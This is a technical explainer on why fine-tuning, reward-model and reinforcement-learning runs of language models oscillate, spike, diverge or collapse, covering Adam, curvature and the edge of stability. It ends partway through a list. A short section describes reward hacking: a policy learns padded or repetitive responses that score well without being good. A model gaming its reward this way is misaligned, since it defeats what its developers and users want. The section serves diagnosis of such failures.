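# Training stability of reward-model and fine-tuning runs

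## How fine-tuning runs work and fail

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned, in a stage called pretraining, to predict text from a very large collection of documents. A pretrained model can continue a passage plausibly, and fine-tuning turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers do this in a series of runs, each of which adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) in many small steps. Some runs oscillate or diverge, some produce a model that gives the same answer every time, and two runs of the same recipe can produce different models.

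### One step of training

The loss measures how far the model's output is from a target, and training tries to reduce it. In ordinary text training, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. It points in the direction that increases the loss, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient over all the examples at every step would take too long, so each step uses a batch, a small random sample of examples, whose gradient only approximates the full one.

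The simplest update rule is gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t, gₜ for the gradient of the current batch, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. Most of the problems in later sections involve η. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) explains that the model learns slowly or gets stuck in a poor region if the rate is too small, and that training typically diverges if it is too large.

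Gradient descent carries nothing over from one step to the next. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones:

mₜ = β1 mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1) gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η mₜ

β1 sets how far back the average reaches, roughly ten steps at the usual value of 0.9. Gradients that keep changing sign cancel out in the average, while gradients that agree add up, so the weights move faster along a long valley and bounce less between its walls. *Why Momentum Really Works* accepts this usual account but adds that momentum also creates oscillations, much as a mass on a spring overshoots its resting point. Many texts leave out the factor (1 − β1), which turns the average into a running sum. At β1 = 0.9 the sum is about ten times as large as the average, so a learning rate quoted under one convention can't be used unchanged under the other.

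Nearly all language-model training uses Adam or a close relative. Kingma and Ba proposed it in *Adam* (2014). It keeps the momentum average and adds a second one, of the squared gradient, separately for every weight:

mₜ = β1 mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1) gₜ

vₜ = β2 vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2) gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β1ᵗ),  v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β2ᵗ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The first line sets the direction of the step. The second line, the second-moment estimate, scales the step for each weight, dividing it by a large number if the weight's gradients have been large and by a small number if they have been tiny. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 would make both m̂ and √v̂ 100 times larger and hardly change the step. As a result, no weight normally moves by much more than η in one step. Kingma and Ba note an exception when a weight's gradient has been zero for a long time and suddenly becomes nonzero. The default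 settings then allow a step of about three times η.

The third line is bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so early on they are too small. After one step with β2 = 0.999, v holds only a thousandth of the squared gradient, and without the correction to v the first step would be about 32 times too long. Kingma and Ba found that omitting the correction often led to divergence when β2 was close to 1. The constant ε (10⁻⁸ by default) prevents division by zero. Their defaults for the averages are β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, so the average that sets the direction covers about ten steps and v covers about a thousand. Language-model developers often use a lower β2, commonly 0.95, which covers about twenty steps.

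Warmup raises the learning rate gradually at the start of a run, usually linearly from zero, so that step t of a T-step warmup uses the rate η · t/T. The rate then commonly decays towards the end of the run. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) call warmup a "ubiquitous heuristic" whose theory remains poorly understood, and propose an explanation based on curvature. Kalra and Barkeshli also consider curvature, and conclude that warmup's main benefit by far is that it lets the network tolerate a larger learning rate later.

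The other tool is gradient clipping. It puts a ceiling c on the gradient norm ‖g‖, the overall length of the gradient across all weights:

if ‖g‖ > c, replace g with g · c/‖g‖

Gradient clipping with a ceiling of 1 shrinks a gradient of norm 20 twentyfold and keeps its direction. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proposed this rule for recurrent networks. It describes a steep wall in the loss, where an ordinary step throws the weights far away and a clipped step keeps them close by. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares clipping to a fuse and describes it as almost standard for large language models. However, a clipped batch counts for less than it should, so over many batches the run no longer follows the true gradient, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that the side effects are hard to analyse. Under Adam, the ceiling does not cap the step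 directly, because Adam rescales the gradient after clipping. Clipping still keeps a single extreme batch from entering both of Adam's running averages at full size.

### Three kinds of run

The three kinds of run differ in where their target comes from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its training began with supervised fine-tuning. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, with example answers written by hired labellers, and the run raised the probability of each token in those answers. The target is fixed before the run starts, and the update is the same as in pretraining.

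The InstructGPT team trained the reward model next. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's, using a comparison loss described in a later section. Because the labellers rank responses without scoring them, the model's scores have no natural zero. Before the next run, the team shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

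That next run used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model under training, now called the policy, writes a response (a rollout), the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) connects this to the first run by showing that the gradient is that of supervised training, except that each response carries a weight equal to its reward. The team used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy.

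The third run trains the policy to score well on the reward model from the second run, so it also pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Unlike in a supervised run, the policy generates its own training data, so a bad update leads to worse rollouts, and the next update learns from those. The reward model also learned mostly from the supervised model's responses, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from that model. To limit this drift, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of the supervised model. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting fresh comparisons of the new policy's responses, training a new reward model, and then training a new policy.

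Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable than training a 6-billion-parameter one. They used the smaller model for policies of every size, partly for this reason and partly to save compute.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides current fine-tuning practice into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, such as a unit test for code, replaces the reward model. Some preference methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. All of these methods use the same update rules.

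Safety training uses the same process as other fine-tuning. Labellers write demonstrations that decline dangerous requests, and they choose the harmless response in comparisons. A reward model learns from those comparisons, and the policy learns from the reward model. Lambert counts safety among the early popular uses of this method, where the aim was a model both helpful and harmless. How much safety the model learns depends on the instructions to labellers. InstructGPT's instructions put helpfulness to the user first for training data, and ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above it only for the final evaluations. The resulting safety behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's other behaviour, so an update that damages those weights can damage it too.

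### Five failures on the curves

Engineers monitor every run by plotting the loss and the gradient norm. For reinforcement learning, they also plot the mean reward, the KL divergence from the starting model, and the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens.

Oscillation is the mildest failure, and it may not count as one. The loss or reward rises and falls around a trend that is still improving. *Why Momentum Really Works* describes these oscillations as a sign that the settings need more tuning, but not a cause for alarm.

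A loss spike is a sudden sharp rise in the loss that later subsides. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes spikes from random fluctuation, because they look like a systematic instability, and from the gentler swings of a run at the edge of stability, a regime that the next section explains. The threshold for calling a point on a loss curve a spike is partly a matter of convention. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, flags a point when its standardised distance from the run's typical loss exceeds 5. A spike's duration matters more than its height. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, while wide ones can reduce benchmark results to nearly random levels.

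Published loss curves can understate how often the loss spikes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports spikes throughout the pretraining of a 375-billion-parameter model. In the first phase, 69% of spike episodes were on branches the team later discarded when it restarted from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The gradient norm was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike. These results come from pretraining, where runs are much longer, and fine-tuning runs may not spike for the same reasons or at the same rate.

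A run diverges when its loss or weights grow and it does not recover. With gradient descent, the loss grows toward infinity. With Adam, the failure can be less obvious. Kalra and Barkeshli describe Adam runs in which the loss levels off with little improvement on its initial value, and they call this a training failure. The loss may flatten rather than shoot up because Adam limits the size of each step.

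In reinforcement learning, collapse is a lasting fall in reward or output quality. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the most common form from a practitioner's perspective. Entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, the responses to a prompt become identical, and the spread of their rewards shrinks to zero. In Verma's runs, the warning signs appeared 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly broke. Verma used one or a few GPUs and offers the thresholds as starting points, so the order of events is probably more useful than the exact numbers.

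The fifth failure is that runs that differ only in their seed can end differently. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. An engineer who trains only once will not see this failure, because no single curve shows it. Sometimes the curves differ, as in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), which shows two runs of a 162-million-parameter model with identical configurations, only one of which spiked. The failure is harder to detect when the curves match but the finished models behave differently on inputs that nobody measured during training.

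### Reward hacking

Reward hacking can ruin a model just as thoroughly, even though training proceeds smoothly. The policy learns to produce responses that score well without being good, such as padded or repetitive ones. Lambert attributes the risk to the reward being at best a proxy for what people want. Verma describes the pattern as a reward that holds steady or climbs while the KL divergence rises and scores from a separate judge not used in training keep falling.

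An unstable run fails to optimise its objective, while a hacked run successfully optimises the wrong one, so a steadier optimiser won't fix hacking and may only produce the bad policy sooner. The two can be hard to tell apart from the generated text alone, because hacked and collapsed policies may both produce repetitive nonsense. You can usually distinguish them by looking at the reward curve. If quality and reward have both fallen, the run has probably collapsed, but if the reward is still high, the reward function is the first thing to check.

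### Rival explanations and their remedies

The names of the failures describe curves and leave the cause open. Researchers have proposed five main kinds of cause:

- Curvature: the loss bends so sharply in some direction that a step of the chosen length overshoots and lands higher up on the other side.
- The optimiser's running averages: Adam's second-moment estimate lags behind the gradients, and the division then yields steps that are too long.
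- Gradient noise: batches are small samples, and the weights wander with the luck of the draw.
- The objective: the loss or reward itself drives the model to extremes, or stops providing a useful gradient, however well the optimiser follows it.
- Rounding error: computers store the numbers in training with few digits to save memory and time, and the small errors build up or bias the updates.

Each of these explanations suggests a different fix. The fix for curvature is a lower learning rate or a longer warmup. For lagging averages, it is a smaller β2, which Bai and colleagues found effective against spikes. For noise, it is larger batches or averaging the weights over many steps; for a faulty objective, a new loss, new data or a new reward; and for rounding error, higher numerical precision where it matters. But a fix that works is weak evidence about the cause. A lower learning rate reduces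 overshoot on a sharp curve, but it also reduces the effect of lagging averages and noisy batches, so its success is consistent with at least three of the explanations.

Engineers have often treated loss spikes without knowing their cause. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the team that pretrained PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, saw roughly 20 spikes. Each time, they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that seemed to have triggered it. The team behind OPT, a model from Meta, instead restarted with a lower learning rate. Skipping makes sense if particular batches cause the spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* tested a version of skipping and found that the spikes came back later, which suggests an instability already present in the weights and the optimiser's averages. *Every FLOP Counts*, however, reports good results from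 skipping the affected update and feeding the same data back in at a random later point. Both findings could hold if skipping limits the damage from each spike without removing the cause.

In reinforcement learning, a wrong diagnosis can waste the whole run. Verma lists two kinds of collapse that both reduce the spread of rewards within a group of responses to zero but need different fixes. In the first, the policy has narrowed to a single way of answering, and the fix is to change the algorithm's limits on each update or to reward higher entropy. In the second, the prompts are so easy that every response passes or so hard that every response fails, which leaves nothing to learn from, and the fix is to choose different prompts.

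## Curvature and the limit on step size

According to the curvature explanation, steps overshoot where the loss bends too sharply. This explanation makes more exact predictions than its rivals because it includes a numerical value for the learning rate at which the overshoot starts to grow.

### The rule on a quadratic

Take a single weight x with loss L(x) = ½λx². The minimum is at zero, and λ, the second derivative, is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

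xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλxₜ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ

Each step multiplies the error (the distance from the minimum) by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only while this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ < 2/η.

Suppose λ = 50, so the largest stable learning rate is 2/50 = 0.04. At η = 0.03 the factor is −0.5. The weight crosses the minimum at every step but lands half as far away, so after ten steps the error is about a thousandth of its starting value. At η = 0.05 the factor is −1.5. The weight still crosses the minimum at every step, but after ten steps the error is 58 times larger and the loss, which grows with the square of the error, is about 3,300 times larger. Both runs oscillate but only the second diverges, so oscillation alone doesn't show that the learning rate is too high.

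With many weights, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) takes the place of λ. On a quadratic loss, the error splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian, and each part follows the rule above with its own eigenvalue as λ. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore limits the learning rate for the whole network. This limit makes progress slow in flat directions. At η = 0.04, the error in a direction with curvature 0.05 is multiplied by 0.998 at each step and takes about 350 steps to halve, so engineers choose a rate as close to the limit as they consider safe.

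### Momentum raises the limit

In the convention without the factor (1 − β), momentum adds up past gradients. Eliminating the running sum from the update leaves a rule in x alone:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)xₜ − βxₜ₋₁

At the limit of stability the weight flips sign at every step without growing or shrinking. Putting xₜ₊₁ = −xₜ and xₜ₋₁ = −xₜ into the rule gives ηλ = 2 + 2β, so the threshold is λ = 2(1 + β)/η. The averaged form that Adam uses multiplies each gradient by (1 − β1), which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by (1 − β1). Its threshold is therefore

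λ = (2/η) · (1 + β1)/(1 − β1)

At β1 = 0.9 this limit is 38/η, 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent. It is higher because gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel in momentum's running average, which damps the oscillation that would otherwise diverge. The average settles at (1 − β1)/(1 + β1) of the latest gradient, or one nineteenth.

*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) derives the averaged version and checks it on the quadratic ½x², where runs with β1 = 0.9 diverged once η passed 38. The paper also gives thresholds for Nesterov momentum, a variant that computes the gradient at a point further along the current direction of travel.

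| Update rule | Threshold on curvature | At β = 0.9 | Largest stable η when λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 2/η | 0.04 |
| Heavy-ball momentum, running sum | 2(1 + β)/η | 3.8/η | 0.076 |
| Heavy-ball momentum, running average | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)) | 38/η | 0.76 |
| Nesterov momentum, running average | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)(1 + 2β)) | 13.57/η | 0.27 |

### Adam and preconditioned sharpness

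Adam rescales each weight's step by √v, so the threshold applies to the preconditioned sharpness instead of the raw sharpness. If v stays fixed, Adam is equivalent to averaged momentum on a rescaled loss with Hessian P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), where H is the original Hessian and P is the diagonal matrix with entries √v + ε. The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of this rescaled Hessian, and its limit is again 38/η at β1 = 0.9.

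For one weight, the preconditioned sharpness is λ/√v. With λ = 50 and √v = 0.01, it is 5,000, well below the limit of 38,000 that applies at η = 0.001. If the gradients then shrink until √v = 0.001, the preconditioned sharpness rises to 50,000 and the weight becomes unstable, although the loss is no more curved than before. Adam can therefore exceed its limit if the loss gets sharper or v gets smaller. The next section covers the case where v is out of date.

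Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, also changes the limit slightly. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) shows that a decay strength γ changes the limit from 2/η to 2/η − γ. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the limit falls from 2,000 to 1,999.9.

In real training v changes constantly, so the fixed-v limit may not apply. To test this, Cohen and colleagues first froze v at its value from the middle of a run and retrained the network from scratch at several learning rates. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stopped there. They then ran ordinary Adam on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with full-batch training, which uses every training image at every step. The preconditioned sharpness again levelled off at the predicted value as they varied η, β1 and β2 in turn, even at β2 = 0.9, where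 v changes fastest and the frozen approximation should be least accurate. Across eight adaptive optimisers, it settled around each optimiser's own threshold, except that with Adam at extremely small learning rates it sometimes levelled off below the threshold.

These results are the best evidence for the curvature explanation, because the formula has no adjustable constant and gave the right level for optimisers with quite different update rules.

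### Why networks reach the limit

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches the threshold of 2/η, then hovers there. The rise is called progressive sharpening, and the regime in which the sharpness hovers near 2/η is called the edge of stability. In one experiment, a small Transformer trained for 15,000 steps on WikiText-2. At every learning rate tried, the sharpness climbed to 2/η and stayed at or just above it. The loss fell at every step before the sharpness crossed 2/η and fluctuated afterward.

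A lower learning rate raises the stability threshold, but the sharpness may then rise to the new threshold. Lowering the rate therefore protects against instability less than the quadratic model implies.

Why networks sharpen is still an open question. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) calls progressive sharpening theoretically unexplained and takes it as given. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that a network sharpens only if its initial sharpness is below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate leaves room for the increase. This condition helps predict when sharpening will happen but does not explain why lower loss and higher curvature so often occur together.

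### Why most runs survive

Past the threshold, training diverges on a quadratic but mostly doesn't on real networks. This is because a real network's curvature varies with its weights, and the oscillation moves the weights to where the curvature is lower. In the central-flow paper, Cohen and colleagues credit this explanation, known as self-stabilisation, to Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023).

Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction, x the current displacement along it, and S the sharpness. Expanding the gradient one order further than usual gives

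∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The first term is ordinary progress. The second flips sign whenever x does, so it cancels over a pair of steps. The third contains x², so its sign stays the same. It points towards higher sharpness, and since gradient descent subtracts the gradient, every step pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, with a strength that grows with the square of the oscillation.

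A loss with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let L(x, y) = ½yx², so y is the curvature in the x direction. With a step size of η = 0.05, the limit on curvature is 2/η = 40. Gradient descent starting at x = 1 and y = 50 would diverge if y were fixed. But each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.05y and subtracts 0.025x² from y. For eight steps, x alternates in sign and grows in magnitude to 18, while the loss climbs from 25 to about 6,400. By then y has dropped to 39, just under the limit. Four steps later, x is below 0.1 and y has settled near 21. On a loss curve, this would look like a temporary spike.

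In the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained, the same cycle repeats on a smaller scale. Their main example is a vision Transformer (a Transformer for images) trained on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01, where the limit is 200. The sharpness reached that limit around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, the loss rose, the sharpness fell below 200, and the oscillation died down. Progressive sharpening then raised the sharpness again. The loss rose and fell over short stretches but declined over the whole run.

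The expansion is only accurate for modest displacements, though. A large enough overshoot can move the weights into a region where this argument no longer applies, and they may not return.

Adam has a second way to regain stability, which Cohen and colleagues found in 2022 by examining a few hundred steps at a time. At a small learning rate, the oscillation produces large gradients, which increase v and bring the preconditioned sharpness back under its limit. The raw sharpness does not have to fall, and it kept rising throughout their runs. At a larger learning rate, both kinds of sharpness dropped together, as they do under gradient descent. As a result, Adam can finish in much more sharply curved regions than momentum alone for the same training time, especially when η or β2 is small. Cohen and colleagues speculate that this depends on how fast v adapts compared with how fast the weights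 move.

### Predicting the path at the edge

Following every swing of an oscillating run is hopeless, but its average path is simpler. A central flow is a differential equation for that average. If only one direction is oscillating, it follows from the expansion above:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation, and it must take the one value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η. Without the second term, the equation is gradient flow, the usual smooth model of gradient descent. Gradient flow follows a different path from gradient descent once the run reaches the edge of stability.

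Cohen and colleagues derived central flows for gradient descent and for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The flows closely predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures over long stretches of training. They also separate the measured loss into the loss along the central path, which falls steadily, and an extra amount due to the oscillation. A jagged loss curve can therefore hide steady progress. The derivation is informal, so the evidence for central flows is the accuracy of their predictions. It also covers only full-batch training, and no version exists yet for random batches.

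*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) accounts for Adam's momentum by following the midpoint of two consecutive steps and the displacement between them, which it treats as a short rod. At the edge of stability, the weights and momentum flip together, so the rod extends through both. The second-moment estimate, v, changes smoothly because squaring the gradient removes the sign flips, so it needs no rod. In tests on three kinds of network, each trained full-batch on 5,000 images, the rod flow stayed several orders of magnitude closer to the true path than a smooth model without oscillation. It was less accurate at high momentum, including near the usual setting of β1 = 0.9. The three main demonstrations used lower values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4.

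Fong and Yang (2026) argue in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* that negative feedback through v keeps Adam at the edge, the same mechanism that Cohen and colleagues had seen at small learning rates. Above the limit, the weights overshoot and the gradients grow, so v increases and the steps shorten. Below the limit, the gradients shrink, so v decays and the steps lengthen. Fong and Yang prove versions of this for simple quadratics with momentum and for more general losses without momentum.

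They also argue that preconditioned sharpness is slightly the wrong quantity, because it measures curvature in the most curved direction even if the gradient has almost no component there. Their alternative, active curvature, is the curvature along the rescaled gradient, in units where the limit is 2. In a small network trained without momentum, preconditioned sharpness in the same units had a median of 3.35, while active curvature had a median of 2.02. With β1 = 0.9 at the same learning rate, the two were nearly equal, at 2.01 and 1.97. Active curvature stayed at the limit for eight of ten Adam variants. In one recurrent language model it was below the limit, with a median of 1.47.

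If active curvature is near 2, consecutive gradients should point in nearly opposite directions, and Fong and Yang saw this reversal over long stretches of training. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. The loss often kept falling smoothly while the gradients reversed, and it was typically lower at the midpoint between two steps than at either end. So most of the movement was back and forth, and the learning came from a slow drift. However, the GPT-2 runs used the same 64 text sequences at every step, which is very different from normal language model training.

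### What small batches change

Real runs draw a new batch at every step, each with its own loss, gradient and Hessian, and this variation lowers the largest stable learning rate. In the single-weight example with an average curvature of 50, suppose half the batches have curvature 0 and the other half 100. The average squared error is then multiplied by (1 − 50η)² + (50η)² at each step, which is below 1 only if η < 0.02. This limit is half what it would be if every batch had curvature 50.

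Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier with Adam on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. At their largest batch size, the preconditioned sharpness nearly reached the full-batch limit. With smaller batches, it stayed further below that limit.

That leaves the question of which quantity, if any, sits at the edge in ordinary training. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose batch sharpness. For each batch B with gradient g_B and Hessian H_B, they take the curvature of that batch's loss along its own gradient,

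g_Bᵀ H_B g_B / ‖g_B‖²

and average it over batches. They report that under plain gradient descent with small batches this quantity settles at 2/η, while the full-batch sharpness is held at a lower value. That would explain the old observation that small batches and large steps lead to flatter regions.

A follow-up, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), gives mixed support. It measured both quantities with the limit, 2/η, set to 200. At a batch size of 100, batch sharpness was about 183 and full-batch sharpness about 200, compared with 208 for full-batch gradient descent. Batch sharpness was near the limit, as predicted, but full-batch sharpness was nearer. The two measures were too close together for the experiment to show much about which one governs the run.

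Under full-batch gradient descent, the loss starts to oscillate when training reaches the edge of stability. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that with small batches the loss can oscillate persistently for other reasons, so an engineer has to measure the curvature to know whether training has reached the edge.

### Measurements in language models

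Measuring sharpness directly requires repeated Hessian-vector products, which the fast attention code used in large models often doesn't support. Most studies have therefore stayed at around 10 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues instead take the next training update, try it at different lengths, and find the smallest learning rate η_c at which the loss goes up. They define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. Measuring it doesn't require the Hessian or any gradients, and usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

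For gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, with most weight on the directions in which the gradient is largest. It can't exceed the true sharpness and may be far below it. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss did not rise until the learning rate reached as much as 40 divided by the sharpness, twenty times the textbook limit. Critical sharpness, active curvature and batch sharpness all measure curvature in the direction the optimiser moves rather than in the direction where curvature is greatest. I expect any useful warning sign to do the same.

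Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released language model. It fell quickly at the start of pretraining, then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens. It kept rising through mid-training, a later stage on 50 billion tokens of selected text that included some instruction-following examples. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of this time, so the limit on sharpness was rising too. The result establishes progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but it doesn't show that the run was at the edge of stability.

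In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss for each batch with a quadratic and simulated training on it at a range of learning rates. A run is at the edge of stability if the simulated weights stay bounded at its actual learning rate but diverge at a slightly higher one. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

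Many, but not all, checkpoints passed this test. The edge disappeared below a certain batch size. In one set of runs, it was common at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 and much rarer at 256. It also disappeared when the learning rate dropped. Runs could return to the edge after a modest drop, but after a large one they stayed stable for as long as the team observed them. Runs with a peak learning rate of 0.04 trained at about ten times the estimated limit and ended with a higher loss than runs at better rates, so a learning rate that is far too high can produce a worse model without making training obviously diverge.

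Cai and colleagues object to batch sharpness because it doesn't reduce to the original definition of the edge when the batch is the whole dataset. They add that most of the evidence for it comes from small image classifiers trained without Adam. In every pretraining run, they found directions of negative curvature, where the loss bends downwards. In these directions the factor 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 at any learning rate, so the quadratic model always diverges eventually. They therefore had to cancel the negative curvature before using their own method to test for the edge. After warmup, the negative curvature was less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature, but because of it the quadratic can describe a real run only for a short time.

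Among these studies, the closest example of a failed run comes from Cohen and colleagues, who in 2022 trained two Transformers to translate English into German with a warmup of 40,000 steps. As the learning rate rose, the limit of 38/η fell, and the preconditioned sharpness fell with it. This fits Kalra and Barkeshli's account of warmup as preparation for a larger learning rate. One model had a layout known to be less stable, and its training failed late in warmup, with a spike in both the loss and the preconditioned sharpness. The curvature explanation predicts that the two would rise together, but one failure isn't enough to establish which rise caused the other.

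### The gap in fine-tuning

There is little evidence on fine-tuning. The closest comes from Kalra and colleagues, who measured relative critical sharpness, which is based on how far a step computed on new data can go before the loss on the old data rises. A higher value means a shorter safe step. They started from the pretrained OLMo-2 7B and mixed mathematics with general web text. When the mix was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for the web text than for the other tasks, so even a short step damaged what the model already knew. The curves for different tasks crossed at around 70% web text, and that mix allowed the largest step without harming any of them.

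The team then trained on 1 billion tokens at various mixes and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, were generally best with little web text and a high learning rate, outside the region where the pretraining loss stays low. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held up best inside that region. The best compromise was about 60% web text with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, close to what the curvature measurement had suggested. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that models pretrained towards flatter regions forget less when fine-tuned. A later section considers whether safety behaviour has a similar basin.

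Both studies concern forgetting, which can happen even in a smooth run. None of the work above tracks sharpness against its limit throughout a supervised fine-tuning, reward-model or reinforcement-learning run.

Fine-tuning may stay further from the edge than pretraining does. At β1 = 0.9, Adam's limit on preconditioned sharpness is about 127,000 for a pretraining rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.8 million for a fine-tuning rate of 10⁻⁵. Fine-tuning runs are also short, which leaves less time for progressive sharpening, and they often use small batches, where Cai and colleagues found the edge less often. On the other hand, pretraining usually ends with a low learning rate, which lets sharpness build up before fine-tuning begins. The new data and objective also change the Hessian, and small gradients can make the preconditioned sharpness large even when the loss is unremarkable. Critical sharpness takes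 little enough compute to log during a fine-tuning run that engineers could check this directly.

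## Adam's running averages and loss spikes

Bai and colleagues argue that most large loss spikes begin when Adam's second-moment estimate, v, gets too small, rather than when the curvature of the loss increases. They say v keeps falling when it should be rising, and this delay turns a small instability into a large one.

### A spike with constant curvature

Their central example has one weight, θ, and the loss ½θ². The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so changes in curvature can't cause anything that happens during the run. Gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. Adam, with β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.99 and ε = 10⁻⁸, fails at much lower rates. The loss falls steadily for a long time and then rises abruptly.

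With a curvature of 1, the limit of 38/η from the previous section becomes a limit of 38 on the ratio η/√v. Bai and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, and the spike began at almost exactly this ratio each time. At η = 0.001, the spike begins when √v is 0.001/38, or about 0.000026. With a learning rate ten times lower, the spike still occurs, but at a √v ten times smaller.

The ratio gets that high because the gradient shrinks much faster than v can. On this loss the gradient equals θ. With β1 = 0.9, θ oscillates around zero with an amplitude that is multiplied by about √β1 at each step, a 5% reduction. But v keeps at least 99% of its value at each step, so √v can shrink by only about 0.5%. After 100 steps the gradient is about 190 times smaller and √v only 1.7 times smaller. By then v consists almost entirely of old gradients and decays at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the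 current gradient.

In the run that Bai and colleagues examined most closely, the ratio crossed the limit at step 782 and the gradients began to grow. v kept falling until step 845 because it rises only when the squared gradient exceeds it, and the gradient first had to grow back from a very small value. Over those 63 steps, √v fell another 27%, which raised the ratio from 38 to about 52.

How long the ratio stays above the limit matters more than how far above it goes. At a ratio of 40, which is 5% above the limit, the momentum rule multiplies the error by about 1.5 at every step. The error grows by a factor of 3.4 over three steps, which looks like an ordinary oscillation, but by a factor of tens of billions over sixty.

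A second run, with β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, oscillated without spiking. √v can shrink by 29% per step while θ shrinks by about 23%, so v stays close to the squared gradient and rises as soon as the gradient does. The ratio hovers around its limit, so this run is again at the edge of stability.

The example also rules out gradient noise and rounding error as explanations. It has no batches, so the gradient has no noise. To check for rounding error, Bai and colleagues raised ε to 0.001 at η = 0.001, which keeps the step ratio below 1. The loss then fell to 10⁻³⁰⁰ without a spike, so the computer's arithmetic can handle losses that small.

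The example can't show that such spikes matter. Adam limits the size of each step, so at η = 0.001 the overshoot can't raise the loss above a few millionths, which is large only relative to the near-zero loss before the spike. The same failure could raise a network's loss far more because Adam updates millions of weights at once, but confirming this would take evidence from networks.

### The five stages

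Bai and colleagues divide a spike into five stages:

1. The loss decreases steadily.
2. Gradients shrink in some layers, usually because those layers have already learned something useful. v shrinks after them and the preconditioned sharpness climbs.
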